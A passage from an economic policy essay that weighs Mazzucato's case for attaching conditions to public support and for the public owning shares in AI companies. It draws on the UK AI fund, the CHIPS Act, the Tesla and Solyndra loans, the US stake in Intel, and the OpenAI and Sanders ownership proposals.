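The lack of conditions follows from how the fund competes for deals. On its website, *Backing British AI Startups*, the UK Sovereign AI Fund promises to match private investors' terms and advertises cheques of £1 million to £10 million. A start-up that can raise £50 million elsewhere will probably turn down £5 million that bars it from ever selling to an American buyer. The companies that accept such terms might be those with no other offers. The state could ask for more in exchange for things private investors can't provide, such as the free computing time the fund also offers, or an NHS contract.

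A purchasing scheme from August 2026 is closer to a mission. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, public bodies set four problems, including NHS productivity, and invite companies to propose their own ways to solve them. Some companies will get money upfront so that small firms can compete. But the health challenge has no numerical target or deadline, and winners keep all the intellectual property they create. A start-up needs its intellectual property to sell abroad, but the NHS could let it keep the rights and still ask for a permanent discount.

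### How much growth is at stake?

Mazzucato and Valletti also warned that Britain could be left with a bigger deficit if growth from AI disappointed. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.07 percent a year over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion's estimate of 1.3 percent a year. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent and almost 14 percent. They also cited a 14 percent jump within months, but that figure comes from a study of customer-support workers and doesn't describe a whole economy.

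Acemoglu's estimate is mostly one multiplication. He took about 20 percent of work tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that it would pay to automate 23 percent of those, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. He then multiplied by an average cost saving of about 14 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

These inputs reflect the AI of about 2023, and models have since become much more capable and much cheaper. If automating half of the exposed tasks were profitable and each saved twice as much, the same formula would give 2.9 percent, before counting any newly exposed tasks or new products. Acemoglu's figure is therefore no longer believable as an upper limit. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from users' conversations that AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. Anthropic sells those models, so this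 is the kind of forecast that Mazzucato and Valletti told readers to distrust, but it is hard to dispute that estimates should rise. Faster growth increases both the public's potential gain from a good deal with AI companies and the harm from a bad condition that delays a useful product.

### Did conditions slow down American chip factories?

The largest recent test of conditions is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for making semiconductors in the United States, for research and for training workers. The rules that the Department of Commerce issued in 2023 included three terms of the kind Mazzucato wants:

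- **Share buybacks.** Companies could not spend the grants on buying back their own shares or on dividends. The department also favoured applicants that promised to limit buybacks for five years.
- **Profit sharing.** A company that received more than $150 million had to hand over part of any cash flow that exceeded its forecast by an agreed margin. The most it could owe was 75 percent of its grant.
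- **Childcare.** A company that asked for more than $150 million had to submit a plan for its workers' childcare.

The ban on using grants for buybacks is weak by itself, because a company can put the grant into a factory and spend the money it saves on buybacks. A promise to limit all buybacks avoids this problem. Profit sharing encourages honest forecasts, even if the government never collects any money. A company that wants a large grant has reason to forecast low profits, but if it expects $5 billion and forecasts $4 billion, it may later have to give up part of the hidden $1 billion.

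Critics in the "abundance" movement, who want government to make it easier to build things, saw the childcare rule as a symptom of what the journalist Ezra Klein called "everything-bagel liberalism", in which government gives a project so many worthy aims that it fails at the main one. He and Derek Thompson developed the argument in their book *Abundance* (2025). Mazzucato, by contrast, supports conditions because they let government require private investment as well as attract it with public money. She points out that companies in the S&P 500 share index spent $795 billion buying back their own shares in 2023. A market-oriented economist would reply that shareholders can invest this money in other companies, which may have better ideas.

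The evidence on speed mostly favours Mazzucato. Makers of the most advanced chips asked for more than $70 billion when the department planned to give them $28 billion, so the terms did not deter them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory, but it announced the delay in 2023, before it had a grant, and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) calls the conditions a "nothingburger", while accepting that too many can sink a project. The strongest evidence for the critics is that TSMC's final award came 27 months after the act became law. Negotiations over conditions may have added to the wait, though the department also had to check the finances of very large projects.

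It is harder to show that the CHIPS Act's conditions achieved much. Intel had already stopped buying back shares in 2021, so its promise to refrain required little change. Mazzucato herself warned that the act would fall short of its potential without proper ways to enforce its terms. A new government can also drop conditions, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with Intel's profit-sharing terms when it took a stake in the company.

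### The moon and the ghetto

Conditions only help if the government has chosen a sensible goal. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not fix its inner cities. Part of his answer was that the landing was a technical goal that engineers had a good idea of how to reach, and everyone could see when they had succeeded. With poverty or poor schools, people disagree about the goal and nobody has a reliable method. Mazzucato agrees that social missions are harder than Apollo, and says they need regulation, changes in behaviour and public participation as well as technology.

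Both kinds of problem appear in Britain's AI plan. Using software to read X-rays is fairly close to a moon landing, since later tests can show whether the software was right. The trials of AI tutors, which DSIT says could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils, are meant to narrow the gap in school results. That gap could widen even if the software taught every child well, because richer pupils might use it more.

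Even the famous moon landing is only limited evidence for missions. In a 2023 working paper, *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that space-race spending raised manufacturing output, but only by about as much as other government spending. By contrast, in a 2021 study of the American economy, Matteo Deleidi and Mazzucato found that mission-oriented research spending raised GDP and private research by more than ordinary public spending did. However, they used military research as their measure of missions, so the study is better evidence for public research than for goals with targets and dates.

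Critics collected evidence in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula. One chapter surveys mission projects around the world and finds that evaluators seldom consider what else the money could have done. Another examines Swedish innovation agencies and argues that missions give officials reasons to protect their own budgets. The editors set out to question missions, so their choice of cases should be treated with the same caution as Mazzucato's. But the complaint about evaluation is fair, and she makes it harder to answer when she dismisses cost-benefit analysis as "static". The benefits she prefers to measure, such as spillovers into other industries, are real, but they are easy to find after the fact for almost any large project.

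Mazzucato's rule of leaving the method open partly answers Mingardi and Diamond's doubts about what officials can know. The health secretary can decide that early diagnosis matters without understanding neural networks. But someone still has to decide whether the next £100 million should buy software or pay radiologists, and if the mission is to use more AI, that choice has already been made. Mazzucato also wants the state to train and hire its own experts instead of relying on consultants. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that this is possible. According to DSIT, it has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has tested 30 frontier models. Testing models is a narrower job than steering an industry, but few people ten years ago would have expected a government office to do it.

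### Can a captured government write good contracts?

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, is more worried about officials' independence than their knowledge. On a September 2026 Chicago Booth Review podcast, he called the common good "the oldest con in Washington", because every lobbyist claims to serve it. Mazzucato wants government to redesign markets, but Zingales said it "keeps getting captured" by the companies in them, a problem economists call regulatory capture.

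Mazzucato shares Zingales's worry about capture. She and Valletti asked what people should make of the head of Microsoft UK chairing the government's industrial strategy council. On the podcast, she argued for writing the common good into contracts from the beginning, but a captured government would write contracts that favor the companies influencing it. In *Directing Growth* she says that a capable state needs civil servants who can act without undue influence from economic interests, but this doesn't explain how to achieve that independence. She also rejects public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as self-interested, arguing that it overlooks the state's role in shaping markets. That doesn't answer Zingales, because officials who shape markets have more to offer a lobbyist than officials who leave them alone.

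Her better reply is that a hands-off government can be captured too. Lobbyists are happy with unconditional grants. A simple public condition, such as a five-year ban on buybacks, may be harder to corrupt than a private negotiation, because journalists and rival companies can check whether the recipient complied. A vague requirement to create "good jobs" offers much less protection.

The British fund shows how difficult the problem is even without lobbyists. Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that the managing partner of the fund, by then worth £640 million, stands to profit from three start-ups it has backed. Two of the interests come from profit-sharing arrangements at venture capital firms where she used to work, and the third is a personal investment. The report draws on her leaked declarations to the department, and holding such interests is not evidence of misconduct. But many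 of the people who can judge AI start-ups already have money in the industry. The state could make them sell their stakes, but that would put off some of the best candidates. It could instead keep them out of decisions about those companies, but that would keep a fund's most experienced investor away from the companies she knows best.

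## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

The head of Britain's AI fund stands to profit personally if some of its start-ups succeed. Taxpayers usually get no such reward when a publicly backed company succeeds, though they bear the loss if it fails. Mazzucato calls this "socializing risks while privatizing rewards", and wants the state to keep a claim on the successes to cover the losses from the failures. Her term for this is predistribution, which means deciding at the time of the deal who will gain, instead of taxing and redistributing later.

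For AI, Mazzucato names three forms the public's claim could take. The state could hold shares in the companies. Publicly funded institutions could license their inventions and collect royalties. They could also own data that AI companies need and set the terms for using it. She doesn't say how large these claims should be or which companies they should cover. Her detailed example comes from electric cars and solar panels.

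### Could Tesla have paid for Solyndra?

In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed loans to Tesla and the solar panel maker Solyndra. Mazzucato calls the two deals nearly identical, at $465 million for Tesla and $500 million for Solyndra, but Solyndra's guarantee was for $535 million. The company had drawn just over $500 million when it went bankrupt in September 2011. Taxpayers lost more than $500 million, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). Tesla repaid its loan early, in May 2013.

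Mazzucato writes that the government would have received three million Tesla shares only if the company had failed, and that it should have been the other way round. The original terms were more complicated. The department held a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 3,090,111 shares at $7.54 each. According to Tesla's annual report for 2012, the department could not use the warrant until December 2018, and the number of shares depended on how much of the loan was still unpaid. Tesla could therefore cancel the warrant by repaying early. This gave it a good reason to repay, but it also meant that the better Tesla did, the less likely the government was to get any shares. In March 2013 the two sides moved the final repayment forward to December 2017. Under the new terms, Tesla would have owed shares only if it had fallen behind on its debt, so Mazzucato's summary was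 about right from then on.

The warrant expired when Tesla repaid the loan on 22 May, as Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2013) records. Six days earlier the shares had closed at $92.20, according to a prospectus from Tesla (2013). If the department had been free to use the warrant at that price, its gain would have been:

3,090,111 × ($92.20 − $7.54) ≈ $262 million.

This is about half the loss on Solyndra. The gain would have been $234 million at $83.24, the price Tesla reported for 14 May, two days earlier.

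Mazzucato's excerpt implies a much larger sum because its share prices are wrong. She gives Tesla's share price as around $9 in 2009 and between $258 and $479 in 2013. Tesla's shares didn't trade publicly until June 2010, after an offering at $17. The $9 matches what private investors had paid by the end of 2009, once their preferred shares are converted into ordinary ones. The 2013 range is harder to explain, because Tesla's annual report for that year gave $259.20 as the highest price of the previous 52 weeks, which is almost the same as her lowest figure. At $258 the warrant would have gained $774 million, easily covering the Solyndra loss.

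The government would still have come out ahead if it had waited. A share price of about $170 would have covered a $500 million loss, and Tesla had passed that price by early 2014. If the government had kept the shares, it would have held about 46 million after two later splits, worth more than $18 billion at the end of 2024. But this argument relies on hindsight about one of the most successful stocks of the century. A fair test of her proposal would apply the same warrant to every company the department backed.

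Her basic complaint holds even when the prices are corrected. The government received interest and an early repayment fee of $10.8 million, but it charged between 0.9 and 3.4 percent, rates based on its own cost of borrowing. Tesla estimated at the end of 2012 that its $452 million of debt would be worth only $367 million at market rates. The $85 million difference is a rough measure of the risk that taxpayers took without being paid for it. The department could have charged more interest instead of asking for shares, but high interest hurts a young company most when it is short of cash, while a warrant costs the company nothing unless it does well. The simplest change would have been to let the department keep the warrant after the loan was repaid.

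Owning shares in Tesla would not have made the Solyndra loan a better decision. The inspector general found that Solyndra had given the department misleading information, and that officials had missed signs of it.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration took the kind of stake in the chipmaker Intel that the Obama administration had failed to get in Tesla. It bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. It paid about $20.50 a share, less than the market price. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, explains that the money came from public funds already set aside for Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military.

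By July 2026, the government's stake in Intel was worth five times what it had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). That is roughly $44 billion, a gain of more than $35 billion on money the government had mostly planned to give away. Judged by whether taxpayers shared in the company's success, as in Mazzucato's Tesla example, the Intel deal has succeeded so far.

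In Marketplace's *Trump 2.0 seems to embrace state capitalism — without the strategy*, an interview from October 2025, Mazzucato repeated that governments should take equity stakes, but called the government's stake in Intel "completely unaligned with any strategy". She also objected that the administration was removing the conditions attached to CHIPS Act money. Futurism's *Economist Warns That Trump's Investments in the Tech Industry Could Crash* reports that she also criticized the deal because nothing in it pushed Intel to develop new products. She would rather see the government support a portfolio of companies in one sector and let competition decide which of them succeed.

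The terms support Mazzucato's point about the lack of conditions. Intel no longer has to return money if it misses its targets, and the government must, with few exceptions, vote for the board's nominees and proposals. An important exception to this lack of conditions is a warrant for another 240.5 million shares, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't require it to do anything new with them.

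Some of the gain may also have come from political pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby cite a newspaper report that the commerce secretary called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. If Apple buys from Intel to please the government, the public's shares rise partly at the expense of Apple's customers and other chipmakers. The gain is also unrealized. Mallaby doubts that the government will ever sell its shares, and asks how the profit would help taxpayers if it doesn't.

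Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the purchase from the start as "a costly mistake and an affront to American free enterprise". A year later, when the share price was far higher, Lincicome warned in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) that one stake had grown into a large and risky portfolio. Klaassen writes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) that by November the government held stakes in 40 companies and had no plan for selling them. By contrast, after the 2008 financial crisis Washington owned about 60 percent of General Motors and 92 percent of the insurer AIG, but sold all its shares in both within about five years.

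Despite their different politics, Lincicome and Mazzucato both object to how officials are choosing companies. Lincicome thinks officials shouldn't choose companies at all, while Mazzucato thinks these officials are choosing them without a purpose. The holdings are spread across several departments and range from rare earths to quantum computing, which is not the competitive portfolio she had in mind.

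### Five percent of OpenAI, or half?

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the government 5 percent of the company. He suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta do the same. A funding round that spring valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident.

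In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The government would get votes and equal representation on each board. A fund would first make direct payments to Americans and later help pay for health care, education and housing.

Neither plan has produced a public stake in a leading AI developer. Congress has not passed Sanders's tax. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Klaassen's November account of the government's holdings lists stakes in chips, minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, but none in a developer of AI models.

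The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. A public fund that held half of Anthropic at that price and half of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation would be worth about $1.3 trillion. If it paid out 4 percent a year, each American could get about $150. Alaska's oil fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year, and matching that nationwide would take a fund of more than $8.5 trillion. Because these companies spend heavily on computing, the fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments.

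Such payments would not replace many lost wages. Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so a loss of 1 percent would be $120 billion a year, more than twice what the $1.3 trillion fund could pay. A better argument for the fund is that it would act as insurance. If AI does replace a lot of human work, the companies that own it will probably be worth far more than they are today, and the public's shares would gain value just when people needed the money.

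Mazzucato's principle fits these plans less well than it fits Tesla. The public paid for much early AI research, but private investors have put up most of the money behind OpenAI and would take most of the losses if it failed. Sanders relies on a different argument, that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. His tax would also take shares from people who bought them under other rules, whereas Mazzucato's predistribution sets terms before the state pays. Wilkins and Tucker cite a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that calls the plan unconstitutional. A one-time tax also works as intended only if investors believe it won't happen again.

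A government rescue would be a much stronger case for public shares. If an AI company asked Washington for help after a crash, taxpayers would be taking a risk that private investors had refused, and could reasonably demand part of any recovery.

### Don't taxes already give the public a share?

Comparing the sums strengthens Westlake's objection to Mazzucato that the public already gets its return through taxes. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21 percent, so a company with $10 billion in taxable profit owes $2.1 billion and keeps $7.9 billion. Even if it paid all of this to its shareholders, a government with a 5 percent stake would receive only $395 million. Altman's offer is therefore worth about as much as raising OpenAI's tax rate from 21 to 25 percent, and Congress could raise the rate for every company without choosing among them.

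Mazzucato replies that companies avoid tax, and shares do have an advantage here. If a company moves its profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, the tax authority loses money but the shareholders don't, because they own the whole group. Shares also rise as soon as investors expect large profits, while a company that is still losing money may owe no profits tax for years.

A government that buys shares at the market price gets the same deal as any other investor and takes the same risk of loss. It gets a better deal only if it pays less than the shares are worth, or asks for them in return for help it would have given anyway. Intel's shares were a bargain because the government had already promised most of the money. As Prospect points out, a government with a budget deficit would have to borrow to buy shares for a fund.

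Supporters of public ownership often point to Norway, but it is at least as good an example of high taxes. Its sovereign wealth fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Much of that money came from taxing oil companies' profits at 78 percent, as well as from the state's own holdings in oil fields.

### Would a part-owner regulate strictly?

Prospect raises the most serious objection to Altman's offer. A government that owned hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason to want the companies to succeed, and so to regulate them leniently. If a safety rule delayed a new model and reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.3 billion on a 5 percent stake and $42.6 billion on a 50 percent stake. Prospect suspects that Altman may see 5 percent as a low price for lenient rules, or for a ban on Chinese competitors. Mallaby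 suggests instead that Altman wants investors to see the government as OpenAI's ally, and likely customer, before it sells shares to the public.

The tax objection and the leniency objection partly weaken each other. If corporate tax already gives the government about a fifth of the profits, it already has a financial reason to be lenient, and another 5 percent adds little to that. But tax revenue gives the government little reason to prefer one American company to another, because whichever wins the business will owe the tax. A stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI. Equal stakes in all the large developers would remove that bias, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and from free models.

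Norway's experience is mixed. Prospect notes that the country still issues licences for oil and gas in the Arctic, which suggests that the income has made it reluctant to stop drilling. But Norway taxes the industry heavily and has charged it for carbon emissions since the early 1990s. Its fund is a poor model for managing this conflict, because its mandate bars it from investing in Norwegian companies, while an American AI fund would own companies that Washington has to regulate.

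### Income without control

Shares don't necessarily give the public both income from AI and influence over what companies build.

| | Public's share | What the public pays | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla warrant | About 2.7%, lost on repayment | A $465 million loan | None |
| Intel | 9.9% | $8.9 billion, mostly grants already promised | Must normally support the board |
| Altman's offer | 5% | Nothing | Not settled |
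| Sanders's tax | 50% | Nothing | Full, with board seats |

The government is Intel's largest shareholder but has almost no say in how the company is run. Tierney objects that this arrangement exposes taxpayers to risk without giving them control. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI with full voting rights would not give the government much control either, because the company's 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the directors. Only Sanders's plan would give the government enough votes to change a company's decisions.

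Wilkins and Tucker defend public ownership as a way to give people a say in how a few AI companies change work and public debate. But Sanders would be giving the votes to whoever was in office, including administrations he opposes. A president could use half the votes at an AI company to delay a dangerous model, but could also use them to win contracts for friends and make a chatbot kinder to the government.

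The usual answer to political interference is an independent fund whose managers invest for the long term and ignore ministers. This would deal with much of Lincicome's worry, but voters couldn't use the fund to steer AI, so they would lose the democratic voice that Wilkins and Tucker want. It would be better for an independent fund to hold shares for the income, without special voting powers, and for the government to steer the companies through laws and contracts that apply whoever owns them. Mazzucato suggests another route to influence in her comments on the CHIPS Act, which she argues could have required companies to put workers on their boards.

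Her other two forms of public claim, licensing and data, may be better suited to steering. When Stanford University licensed the patent on Google's original search method, it took shares in return and later sold them for $336 million. A licence can also restrict how a company uses an invention or what it charges. Licensing has limited value for most AI research, which scientists publish openly, but public bodies still control some data that companies can't get elsewhere. A health service could let a company train a diagnostic model on its scans if the company agreed to provide the finished model for free and not to use the scans for anything else. The service would have to settle these terms before handing over the data, because it is very hard to remove a patient's scan from a model already trained on it.
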